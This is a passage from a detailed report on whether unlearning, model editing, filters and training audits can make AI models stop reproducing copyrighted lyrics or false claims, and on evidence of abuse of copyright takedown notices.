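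The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had just added to the model. The figure was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing among four choices would give at least 25 per cent, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Representation misdirection still left most of the birthdays recoverable.

This difference makes the good results on TOFU and MUSE weaker evidence, because those benchmarks also add the material shortly before unlearning it. A commercial chatbot learned the songwriter's chorus during its original training, probably from many copies. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of added facts, using short answers to multiple-choice questions, so their 88 per cent does not estimate how much of a lyric survives. A model that passed their test might also still hold the facts, if each one were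 hidden in a different place.

### How well edits last

An edit to one statement can leave the model with others that imply it, just as an edit about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answers about Seattle. A chatbot might stop calling Mira Halden a fraudster but still state that she lost an appeal and spent two years in a named prison. If someone asked what the appeal was about, the chatbot could repeat the accusation.

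Researchers have started to test whether someone can still deduce a forgotten fact from what a model retains after unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes Eval-DU, a benchmark for this. A company that corrects false statements should run a similar check, because a reader who infers a false statement is misled as badly as one who reads it directly.

Edits also make a model less accurate about related facts. After a single ROME edit, GPT-J lost about one in twenty of its correct answers about similar subjects. If the edit concerned a head teacher, those subjects might be other head teachers, who never complained and have no reason to check the chatbot's answers about them.

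Edits made one after another damage a model far more than edits made together, and MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts in one batch with almost no damage. A company could therefore keep a list of all its corrections and apply the whole list to the original model in one batch each month. The published results make this plausible for up to about 10,000 simple facts in a small model, but not for a correction as awkward as Halden's.

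### Similarity beyond exact copying

Most tests of whether a model has unlearned copyrighted material look for exact or nearly exact text. The 2024 survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* argues that such tests may be enough, because copyright protects the form of expression, not the facts. But protected expression can include more than exact wording. Under EU law, a court may also consider how an author developed the characters and arranged the events.

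Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning reduces this broader similarity. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, in English and modern Dutch translations. They used NPO to unlearn about 130 of the passages. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the outputs' similarity to the originals from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical).

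| Similarity to the unlearned passages | Before training on them | After training | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 English, 0.04 Dutch | 1.00 English, 0.97 Dutch | 0.15 to 0.20, with no exact copies |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 English, 0.08 Dutch | 1.00 English, 0.97 Dutch | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and fictional world | 0.21 English, 0.04 Dutch | 0.99 English, 0.95 Dutch | 0.15 to 0.35 |

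A company that tested only for exact copies would report complete success. The other ratings also fell a long way, but not to zero. In English, the model had scored 0.21 for characters and plot before it was trained on the passages, so much of the remaining similarity may be common to the genre. The Dutch model started much lower, so its remaining similarity is harder to explain by genre. The averages also hide the outputs an author would take to court, which were still very similar to the original in their characters or fictional world.

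Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that the unlearned models did not return to their starting point. Their averages support this for Dutch, but the table they cite for their formal test compares the unlearned models with the trained ones, and only on passages outside the forget set. They also acknowledge that no legal expert has validated the ratings. A style rating of 0.3 is not evidence of infringement, because anyone may write in another author's general style.

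Their criticism of existing tests is still sound. They cite *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) for the related finding that a model can pass a test on the text it should forget and still reproduce material derived from that text, such as fan fiction. A songwriter faces the same problem with translations and altered verses. The orders against Suno also prohibit altered versions of the songs, so a test for exact copies could not show that a company was complying.

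### The case for unlearning anyway

Many of the worst results for unlearning come from methods that researchers have since improved. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after 4-bit compression, copying scores were 5.79 for MUSE's news articles and 0.87 for the novels. Both are lower than the scores of the compressed retrained models in the earlier study. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent return of forgotten material after compression, though 4-bit models lost some of their usefulness. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that kept copying and knowledge scores lower than NPO did after later training.

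This progress answers much of the objection about compression, but not Deeb and Roger's objection, because the MUSE results still concern text that researchers added just before unlearning it.

The other defence is that the law may not require perfect erasure. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance, but they suggest policymakers think in terms of "reasonable best efforts". Ren and colleagues ask whether complete removal is necessary. Deeb and Roger themselves accept that, for safety, it may be enough to make information sufficiently hard to reach.

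How far this defence goes depends on the legal duty. The European code of practice calls for proportionate safeguards, which could include a carefully tested unlearning method. The European Data Protection Board asks whether the risk of extraction is insignificant, given the means people are reasonably likely to use. Those means clearly include compression and further training, so a developer would have to test for both. Under the Munich orders, a company that still stored the song would be in breach, however hard it had tried to remove it.

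A standard of reasonable effort also requires more than many published tests provide. A developer knows that its customers compress models, and can check a compressed copy before release with little effort. If it tests only the full-size model, it can't reasonably claim to have done its best.

### Which demands present methods can meet

Stopping a hosted chatbot from reciting one particular chorus is the easiest demand to meet, because the developer controls every copy, can choose whether to compress the model, and can repeat the tests after each update. Unlearning can greatly reduce the copying, and a filter can catch some of what remains. The chatbot will probably perform somewhat worse elsewhere, most likely when answering questions about similar songs.

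Lasting removal is harder to ensure in an open-weight release because the developer can't test every change that users might make. With the newer methods, the removal has a reasonable chance of surviving ordinary compression. The effect of further training is less predictable, and the developer can't recall the model if it starts producing the chorus again.

Nobody has shown that unlearning can remove a lyric or an address from the parameters of a large commercial model. The clearest evidence of removal comes from experiments on small models and recently added material. If a model learned the material in its original training, it is safer to assume that unlearning has hidden most of it rather than removed it. That may still help a person whose address a chatbot keeps revealing, but the developer shouldn't describe it as erasure.

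Current editing methods can probably correct a date of birth such as Schrems's, at least for questions that use his name. They are much less certain to correct an accusation such as the one against Holmen, because an editor has to change several linked claims and then check what a reader could infer from the rest. A developer can stop a model from producing a character when a prompt uses the character's name, but there is no accepted test for whether the pictures or stories the model still produces are too similar to the character.

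Takedown demands are hardest to meet when they arrive by the thousand. A developer may be able to make many simple factual edits in one large batch, but probably can't unlearn songs or books over a long series of requests without accepting a steadily worse model or periodically training a new one.

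## Can anyone check that a remedy was carried out?

When a company tells the songwriter it has "removed" the chorus, it may mean that the chatbot no longer produces the chorus, that the company has changed the model's parameters, or that it left the chorus out of the training data. Anyone can test the chatbot's answers, but checking the parameters requires access to the model, and checking the training data requires records that the company couldn't have rewritten afterwards.

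Evidence that a remedy did one thing rarely shows that it did another. A filter can block an output but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the output's absence doesn't show that the model was changed. Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining gives no guarantee about outputs, so proof of retraining doesn't show that the output has stopped.

### Testing through a chat window

A chatbot can recite a song on one attempt and fail on the next because it picks each token partly at random. A claimant may therefore have to send the same prompt many times.

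According to the *Suno* judgment by LG München I, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered identical prompts into Suno 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan", 14 times for "Daddy Cool", 12 times for "Forever Young", 8 times for "Rasputin" and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5".

Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 176 yields a copy. The chance that *n* prompts all fail to produce one is

(1 − 1/176)<sup>*n*</sup>

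With 20 prompts, the chance of finding no copy is about 89 per cent, so a songwriter who tried 20 times and found nothing would have learned very little. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one copy requires log 0.05 / log(1 − 1/176), or about 526, prompts. The same formulas give the following results for other rates.

| Prompts that yield a copy | Chance that 20 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of a copy |
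|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.3% | 11 |
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 59 |
| 1 in 176 | 89% | 526 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 29,956 |

The rate of 1 in 176 for "Atemlos" was hypothetical, not measured. According to PPC Land, the court thought the effect on the market would be evident even if only every fourth or every 176th prompt produced a substantially similar piece. GEMA said that its other prompts had also produced infringing outputs, and that it had chosen the most striking one for each song. If so, the true rate was higher than 1 in 176.

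A claimant who finds no copies can still put an upper limit on the rate at which prompts produce them. If *n* prompts produce none, the claimant can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when the rate *p* is small, and *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. The limit is about 15 per cent after 20 prompts and 1 per cent after 300. On a popular service, a 1 per cent rate could still mean 10,000 copies for every million such requests.

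A short test is more useful when the songwriter knows how often the chatbot recited the chorus before. If it did so in one attempt out of four, 20 prompts in a row without the chorus would be very unlikely unless something had changed. Before sending the demand, the songwriter should decide what counts as a copy, then record every attempt to measure the rate. Picking the most striking output, as GEMA did, gives good evidence that a model can infringe, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with later.

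Such tests are affordable. Suno made two recordings for each prompt and allowed 10 free recordings a day, or 2,000 a month for $30. The claimant could run 526 prompts over 106 days for free, or within a month for $30. Listening to the 1,052 recordings would take about 53 hours if each lasts three minutes. Lyrics are easier to check because software can compare the text.

All these figures hold only if the attempts are independent and the rate stays the same. If a chatbot always picks the most likely token, repeating a prompt produces the same answer, so the songwriter has to vary the wording. A clean result also covers only the kinds of request the songwriter tried.

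### Filters that come and go

An output filter is the easiest remedy to test, because the songwriter already knows which prompts used to work. But the company can easily switch the filter off, raise its threshold or leave it out of a new product, and the songwriter will find out only by asking for the song again. A dishonest company could also apply the filter only to accounts it recognises as the songwriter's.

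Repeated tests on random days, from accounts that the company can't identify, reduce this risk. Suppose a company's filter is off on 10 per cent of days, and any test on one of those days would detect it. The chance that every test in a year misses those days is 28 per cent with twelve tests, but 0.4 per cent with weekly tests. The agreement in *Concord* sets no such schedule.

### What an auditor can learn from the parameters

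An auditor who has the model's parameters can calculate the probability of the chorus, as Cooper and colleagues did with books, instead of trying prompts until one produces it. Output filters don't affect this calculation. The auditor can also compress the model or train it further, since both have brought back supposedly forgotten text in experiments.

The auditor can compare hashes of the old and new files to confirm that the company changed something. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. But a new hash shows only that something changed, which could be a single irrelevant parameter.

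An auditor can use these tests to prove that a model still holds the lyric by getting the model to output it. Failing to extract the lyric is weaker evidence that it was removed, because someone else may know a better way to extract it.

Companies may refuse to show outsiders their parameters at all. A zero-knowledge proof offers a way around this, since it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply the idea to language models:

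1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a text.
2. The company sends a cryptographic commitment to its parameters. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the contents but stops the company from swapping them later.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company calculates the result and proves that it came from the committed parameters.

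For a lyric, the result would be the model's total loss over the text's tokens. A low loss is the usual sign of memorisation. If a model gives every token of a 50-token chorus a probability of 99 per cent, the loss is about 0.5, compared with about 115 if the probability is 10 per cent.

Liang and colleagues' prototype took 131 seconds to generate a proof of the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. That is fast enough to use in handling a real complaint, although the largest commercial models are much bigger.

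The company commits to its parameters before it sees the test, so it can't adjust the model in response. But in a takedown case, the songwriter has already told the company which song is at issue. The auditor should hold back some test texts, such as misspelled transcriptions or unusual lead-ins to the chorus, until the company has committed.

The company could also run one model for the auditor and another for its customers. Other systems, including zkLLM and zkGPT, can prove that a given answer came from a committed model. Combining both kinds of system would cover the auditor's test and the customers' service, but the company would need a separate proof for every answer someone wanted to check.

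### Why parameters can't prove unlearning

Even with full access, nobody can confirm from a model's parameters alone that the company left a particular text out of training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same parameters can arise with or without the text.

The reason lies in how training works. At each step, the program takes a small group of examples, a minibatch, and works out how each one would change the parameters. It then applies the average:

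*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> − η × (average gradient over the minibatch)

Each training step moves the parameters according to the average gradient over a minibatch, scaled by the learning rate η, and different minibatches can have the same average. Suppose the lyric would raise a parameter by 3 and a news article would lower it by 1, for an average increase of 1. Two other articles that would raise it by 0.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so no one can tell from the resulting parameter which pair the company used.

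A company could exploit this to fake unlearning. It would leave the model as it is and rewrite the training record, replacing each minibatch that contained the lyric with one that has almost the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that large enough minibatches make forging as accurate as desired, because the averages of large random samples from the same source are close together. In experiments with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they matched the original steps to within about a millionth using minibatches of 1,000 images.

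The problem has been compared to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. Similarly, an exact copy of a popular song's chorus on a fan site has the same effect on training as the copy on the official page, so a company could replace the official page with the fan site in its record and the record would still be consistent. An auditor therefore has to search the whole dataset for the song, not just for the songwriter's page.

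Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and not of the finished model. At most, a company can show that it ran a suitable procedure in a way outsiders could audit.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than those experiments implied. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that honestly repeating a training step gives slightly different results, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The errors in forged steps were often at least thousands of times larger than these differences, so a verifier who replayed those steps would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a random search is extremely unlikely to find a suitable substitute unless someone engineers the data for the purpose.

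These replies make a forged record less of a threat, but they don't show that unlearning can be proved from a model's final parameters. To replay a step, the verifier needs the parameters saved before and after it and the data the company says it used, and a finished model contains none of this history.

The uncertainty also doesn't help a company whose chatbot reproduces a whole song, because the model must have learned the words from somewhere, even if nobody can say which page. A model's parameters can provide strong evidence that a work was in the training data, but not that it was absent.

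### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. The usual method scores the text, for example by the probability the model assigns to it, and compares the result with scores for texts that can't have been in the training data. Training data tends to score higher, but the two groups overlap. A song made of stock phrases may score high even if it wasn't in the training data, and a song that appeared once among trillions of tokens may leave no detectable trace.

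Suppose a test flags 20 per cent of the songs that were in the training data and 5 per cent of those that weren't. If a songwriter starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a song was in the data, a flag raises that to 80 per cent, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 46 per cent. Such a test can support an accusation that a company used a song, but it provides almost no evidence that the company left one out.

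*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that membership inference tests cannot reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular record, especially if the model is large. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of proving that a company did not train on particular licensed data.

Unlearning makes the result even harder to interpret. In the MUSE tests, some unlearned articles scored as less familiar than articles the model had never been trained on. A low score might therefore mean that the company had trained the model on the lyric and then suppressed it.

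In tests proposed by some researchers, data owners plant a marker in their work before a company collects it. If the model reacts to the marker, the company used the work, and if the reaction disappears after a deletion request, the company may have deleted the work. But Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) note in *ZK-APEX* that a dishonest company can get around such tests. The tests also can't help a songwriter whose unmarked lyric is already in the model.

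### Auditing the unlearning method

An auditor can instead test whether the company's unlearning method works in general. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo do this in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) by repeating training and unlearning many times. In each run, they choose a random half of some candidate data, train a model on that half together with the retain set, and have the model unlearn that half. The auditor sees only the final model and tries to guess which half was chosen. If unlearning worked perfectly, the guesses would be no better than chance.

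The auditor's success gives a minimum value for ε, the number that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from one trained without the data. For a small text model trained on Shakespeare, continuing to train on the retain set gave a minimum of about 16. At that value, at least one outcome is about 9 million times more likely under one procedure (unlearning or training without the data) than under the other. Gradient ascent followed by ordinary training gave a minimum of only 0.17 on the same text but about 80 on a set of photographs, so a method that appears to work on one kind of data can fail badly on another.

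The audit also found that one method's mathematical proof of unlearning didn't apply, because the proof assumes a simple kind of loss function that neural networks don't have. The method's minimum on the photographs was 142.5, the worst result of all. A company that advertises "certified" unlearning should therefore have to show that its model meets the conditions of the proof.

Passing the audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set one certified method's official limit at 100,000, which is too loose to be meaningful, its minimum values were near zero because the audit wasn't sensitive enough to find a problem.

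For each uncertified method, the researchers trained 60 models and applied the method to each. Nobody could afford to do that with a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A regulator could use small models to reject weak methods before companies relied on them, but success on a small model wouldn't prove that the method had worked on a particular lyric in a large one.

### What a court can learn from training records

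A court can order a company to disclose its training data. Experts can then search the files for a song's chorus, including misspelled versions, and read the company's exclusion list. Finding the song settles the question, but a failed search shows only that the song is missing from the files the company handed over. The company may have trained the model on other files.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way to link the files to the model. The company gives a trusted verifier its data, its code and the parameters it saved at intervals during training. The verifier then makes several checks:

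- Models temporarily fit the data they have just seen unusually well. The verifier looks for this effect after each stretch of training, which helps to expose invented records.
- The company must calculate its starting parameters and the order of its data from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing one document would change the whole order, so the company can't easily construct a second dataset that fits the same record.
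- The verifier repeats some stretches of training and compares the results with the saved parameters.

The new checks add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, not counting the repeated stretches. Choi and colleagues tested them mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The checks caught several kinds of false record, but a company could still add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few stretches of training without being detected. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". The test run used about 8.8 billion tokens, of which a 400-token lyric would be one part in 22 million.

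*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that comes closer to what the songwriter needs. It makes a signed entry at every training step, with fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after. Each entry depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The software also repeats a random 1 per cent of steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. An auditor can use the record to confirm that the company trained on a certain text. With access to the model and the training data, the auditor can also confirm that it didn't.

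Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training took at most 19% longer than usual. The system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to corrupt a model's behaviour.

One hidden lyric is much harder to catch. If the software repeats 1 per cent of steps at random, the chance that it repeats at least one of *k* falsified steps is

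1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>

The auditor's chance of detecting the lyric is 1 per cent if the company used it in one training step, 63 per cent if the lyric appeared in 100 steps, and 95 per cent only once it appeared in 299. Repeating more steps would improve the odds but make training more expensive. Fingerprints match only exact text, so the auditor would have to search separately for misspelled transcriptions.

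The fast version of the system depends on a disguised program running on the company's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the company can't tamper with it. Recording must also start when training does, so it can't provide a trustworthy history of models that have already been trained.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Training records reveal a great deal, and a company may not trust a verifier with its whole dataset. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove that objection. In a design called ZkAudit, the company commits to its dataset and parameters and proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. Auditors can then ask questions about the committed dataset and parameters. In principle, the songwriter could learn that the dataset didn't contain the chorus without seeing the dataset.

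*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes work on such proofs as still at the stage of definitions and prototypes. The difficulty is that the company must prove every training step, and some of the systems tested so far are tiny:

- *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites a system for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. One pass through about 262,000 examples took 72 seconds and produced a proof of 350 megabytes.
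- *zkDL* (2023) proved each training step in less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters.
- Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for an image network called VGG-11, according to Liang and colleagues.

The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues checked had 18,000 steps. Even if each step took only 15 minutes to prove, as it did for the much smaller image network, proving the whole run would take about half a year. A commercial model has thousands of times as many parameters as either model.

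Repeating the training is much faster than proving it was done. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reports that a step Kaizen took minutes to prove took only seconds to repeat. But an auditor who repeats the training has to see the data, which the proof was meant to avoid.

The same techniques can also apply to unlearning. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which the company retrains without the deleted material and proves that the new model came from the reduced dataset. They warn that a valid proof can still be misleading. If the company chooses which examples go into each minibatch, it may be able to imitate the effect of the deleted examples. A near-duplicate left in the dataset can have the same effect as a deleted example, even if the company is honest.

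Their system therefore selects the minibatches with a random draw that outsiders can verify. It also looks for remaining examples that affect the model in much the same way as the deleted material. This check could reveal leftover copies of the songwriter's lyric.

Maheri and colleagues consider proofs of full retraining impractical and instead prove that specific edits were made to a model. Their system is for companies that distribute a model to phones, where each copy adapts to its owner's private data. To remove something, the company sends out a list of parameters to set to zero, and the phone adjusts other parameters to limit the damage to the model. The phone then generates a proof that it made exactly these changes, without revealing the owner's data or model. Generating the proof took about two hours for an image-recognition model.

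This would help the songwriter if a phone maker had licensed the chatbot, because the developer could check that each phone had installed the change. But the proof shows only that the phone followed the instructions. If the list of parameters was badly chosen, the chatbot could still recite the chorus on every phone, even if each phone had provided a valid proof.

### Checks available for each remedy

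The table assumes a cooperative company or a court order wherever someone needs more than a chat window.

| Remedy | What someone can check | Who can check, and with what access | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Whether known prompts still produce the work | The claimant, with a chat window and enough attempts | Whether the filter stays on, covers other products and catches untried prompts; the model may still hold the work |
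| Refusal training | Whether the model declines known requests, and how likely the text is if it doesn't | The claimant, with a chat window; an auditor, with the parameters | Whether another wording gets past the refusal |
| Unlearning | Whether the parameters changed, how likely the text now is, and whether compression or further training brings it back | An auditor, with the old and new parameters; a zero-knowledge proof can cover the model's loss on chosen texts | Whether an untried method could recover the work |
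| Model editing | Whether the false statement has gone across different wordings and languages, and whether related answers are still correct | The person concerned, with a chat window; an auditor, with the old and new parameters | Whether readers can infer the falsehood from other answers, and whether the edit damaged facts that nobody tested |
| Concept erasure | Whether a name or description still produces the character or face | The owner or the person depicted, with the image generator | Whether other descriptions or uploaded pictures still work, and whether a court would find the remaining images too similar |
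| Retraining without the work | Whether the dataset lacks the work and its copies, and whether that dataset produced the model | A court's expert or an auditor, with the data, saved parameters and a protected record from the start of training | Whether the company added a small amount of undeclared data, and whether the new model can still produce the work |
| Withdrawal or destruction | Whether the service has closed and the files have gone from known servers | Anyone, for a public service; a court's expert, for the servers | Whether copies survive elsewhere, including downloaded ones |

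## What the record of takedown abuse shows

The songwriter in these examples really wrote the song, but a company that receives a takedown letter can't assume the sender's claim is valid. Checking the claim may be as hard as checking the remedy. The sender may own nothing, or may only want to remove a bad review.

Digital-rights groups and many researchers who study takedown notices think that an easy right to removal invites abuse. They argue that a notice costs almost nothing to send and that a website that wants to avoid court will usually comply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) adds that automatic copyright filters block lawful uses and let claimants extract money from video creators. Rights holders reply that most notices are accurate and that piracy is a far bigger problem than mistaken removal. They say they aim their automated notices at the "worst of the worst" sites, many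 of which are beyond the reach of American courts and ignore notices.

Both sides have real evidence, because error rates differ greatly between senders.

### A hand check of takedown requests

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield made the most detailed check of whether notices are justified. They collected every available notice from May to October 2013 from Lumen, a public archive to which Google, Twitter and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. Because one notice can list hundreds of web addresses, they counted each address as a separate request, for a total of about 108 million.

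They and a team of law students then examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand. For each request, they compared the work the sender named with the material at the address, and noted whether the request identified both clearly, whether fair use might apply, and whether the complaint was about copyright at all.

In 4.2 per cent of the sample, the address led to something plainly not the named work. Allowing for sampling error, that means between 2 and 7 million misdirected requests in six months. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *House of Usher*. Another, meant to protect Paramount's *An Officer and a Gentleman*, targeted *Anchorman*, a different Paramount film.

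Urban and colleagues also found that 28.4 per cent of requests raised clear questions about their validity. The most common question, in 15.4 per cent of the sample, was whether the request met the legal requirements, such as identifying the work properly. Possible fair use came up in 7.3 per cent of requests, and 2.3 per cent concerned something other than copyright. News reports overstated the finding when they claimed that almost 30 per cent of takedown requests are faulty, since a vague request against a pirate site may still be justified.

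Almost all these requests came from automated systems, mostly run by agents for music, film and pornography companies. Urban and colleagues therefore took a second sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where most senders were individuals or small businesses. In this sample, 70.2 per cent of requests were doubtful. One person in Sweden had sent more than half of the sample, mostly using copyright notices against written posts she considered defamatory or threatening. Without her requests, the doubtful share was 36.8 per cent.

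Automated senders tended to misidentify the work or its location, while people acting for themselves more often had a weak claim. Excluding the Swedish sender's requests, nearly one in six image requests concerned something that copyright may not cover, and one in nine raised a question of fair use. Several platforms also said in interviews that the best predictor of a bad notice was a sender who had sent few or no notices before.

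### What the sample can't show

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a reply on Nova Southeastern University's copyright website, argues that the study covered mainly notices to Google and so can't support a claim about all takedown notices. The objection is correct, and Urban and colleagues give the same warning. Google Web Search received 99.8 per cent of the requests in their data, and YouTube does not send its notices to Lumen. Google helped fund the research, though Urban and colleagues state that it did not direct the work or see the results before publication.

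The error rates for Google Search are probably too low. In 26 per cent of cases, the reviewers could no longer see the targeted material, and they assumed that these requests were valid unless other evidence suggested otherwise. If mismatches were as common among these requests as among the rest, the mismatch rate would be about 5.7 per cent instead of 4.2. That estimate may be too high, since some pages had probably disappeared because they were infringing. But Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of those it had rejected, which would make the senders look more accurate than they were.

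A reviewer can see from a notice that the claim is weak, but usually can't tell whether the sender was lying or misunderstood copyright law. The study therefore measures doubtful requests, only some of which are abuse. The notices are also 13 years old, and the volume has grown enormously since then.

### The newest figures from Google and YouTube

People and companies reported more than 5 billion web addresses to Google Search in 2025, according to *A DMCA "Bot War"* by TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright and file sharing. Link-Busters, an agent for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of them. Google removed about 54 per cent of the addresses. Another 35 per cent were not in its index, so it blocked them from appearing later, and 8 per cent were duplicates. It took no action on about 3 per cent.

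That last figure isn't an error rate, because Google could only choose whether to remove the 57 per cent that were in its index and not duplicates. It kept about one in 19 of those. Google probably handles most requests with software, and tends to catch mistakes when the target is well known, such as Wikipedia or *The New York Times*, so small websites have less protection.

YouTube gives more detail about abuse because it offers several removal tools. Anyone can use its public webform, the Copyright Match Tool looks for copies of a user's videos, and the Enterprise Webform is for organisations that send many requests. YouTube published these results for July to December 2023.

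| | Public webform | Copyright Match Tool | Enterprise Webform |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube removed the video | 86.3% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Rejected as abuse | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Rejected as invalid for another reason | 6.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Rejected because fair use or a similar exception might apply | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Removals that led to a counter-notice | 7.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

YouTube counts a notice as abuse when its reviewers think the sender probably made a false claim of ownership on purpose. The tool open to everyone attracts by far the most abuse, which supports the view that easy access encourages it. Reviewers catch a good deal of it, but the figures can't show how much they miss, because a successful fake notice appears in the table as an ordinary removal.

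TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that YouTube again classed more than 6 per cent of webform requests that year as probable false claims of ownership, and that uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of webform removals.

Nearly all copyright actions on YouTube go through a fourth tool, Content ID. Selected rights holders supply recordings, and the software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track it or take its advertising income. In 2025, 4,454 rights holders made 2.5 billion claims, and in over 90 per cent of cases they took the income and left the video online. Uploaders disputed 0.51 per cent of the claims and won 67 per cent of those disputes.

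### Why few disputes don't mean few errors

The dispute rate for takedown claims depends on how many claims are wrong and on how many people bother to object. A low rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the claims are accurate, though rights holders often treat it as evidence that they are.

In 2025, successful disputes came to about 0.35 per cent of all Content ID claims. Even assuming that every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim, the published figures are consistent with very different error rates. If everyone who received a wrong claim disputed it and won, 0.35 per cent of claims were wrong. If only one in ten did so, the share was 3.5 per cent, and if only one in 50 did, it was about 17 per cent.

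Some disputes may also have succeeded against valid claims. A dispute goes first to the claimant, and the uploader wins automatically if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days. A claimant may not respond because the video earns too little to be worth the trouble.

Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a copyright claim. A video that earns very little isn't worth a dispute. People who live off their channels have more to lose, because a dispute can lead to a formal removal request and a strike against the account. YouTube closes accounts that get three strikes. *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, a blog post, quotes the EFF's finding that video makers would rather give up income or re-edit lawful work than risk their accounts. In the second half of 2023, only 6 per cent of uploaders whose first dispute failed went on to appeal, although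 more than half of all appeals succeeded. Some of those who didn't appeal presumably knew they were in the wrong.

False claims can go unchallenged for years. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* describes a case in which US prosecutors charged two men in 2021 with stealing millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as rights holders on YouTube. The men had claimed more than 50,000 songs over about four years through Content ID, a tool to which YouTube limits access partly to prevent abuse. Both later pleaded guilty.

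A better way to measure errors is to upload material whose copyright status is known and see how the system treats it. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos. They found that the matching technology was advanced and looked for weaknesses in the arrangements around it. Accurate software can still enforce a false claim if the person who supplied the recording didn't own it. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own.

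### Competitors, backdaters and reputation firms

YouTube lists four common types of takedown abuser: impersonators, competitors, "reputation managers" who use copyright to remove criticism, and "backdaters" who pretend to have published something first. All four also appear in cases outside YouTube.

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam whom it accused of sending thousands of fraudulent takedown notices from at least 65 accounts. The notices covered more than 117,000 web addresses, many belonging to online shops. According to Google, the men were linked to sites that sold printed T-shirts and wanted rival sellers removed from its search results. A shop that is missing from Google's results in the weeks before Christmas loses holiday sales, even if Google later restores it.

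Backdating works against journalism because a search company has no simple way to find out who wrote an article. The abuser copies a critical news story onto a new blog, dates the copy earlier than the original, and sends Google a notice claiming that the newspaper copied the blog. A blog's owner can edit the date on a post, but a hurried reviewer may accept it and remove the real article from search results. In 2022, Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use this method. Many targeted reports of crime or corruption.

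Some firms sell such removals as a service. In 2023, news organisations led by the non-profit Forbidden Stories published an investigation of the Spanish reputation company Eliminalia, based on nearly 50,000 of its leaked internal files. The files listed around 1,500 clients, some of whom had convictions or were under investigation for serious crimes. Reporters and the digital-security group Qurium linked the company to false copyright complaints and to a network of fake news sites that pushed unwelcome stories down the search results. They also found letters citing the GDPR from a sender who pretended to work for the EU authorities in Brussels.

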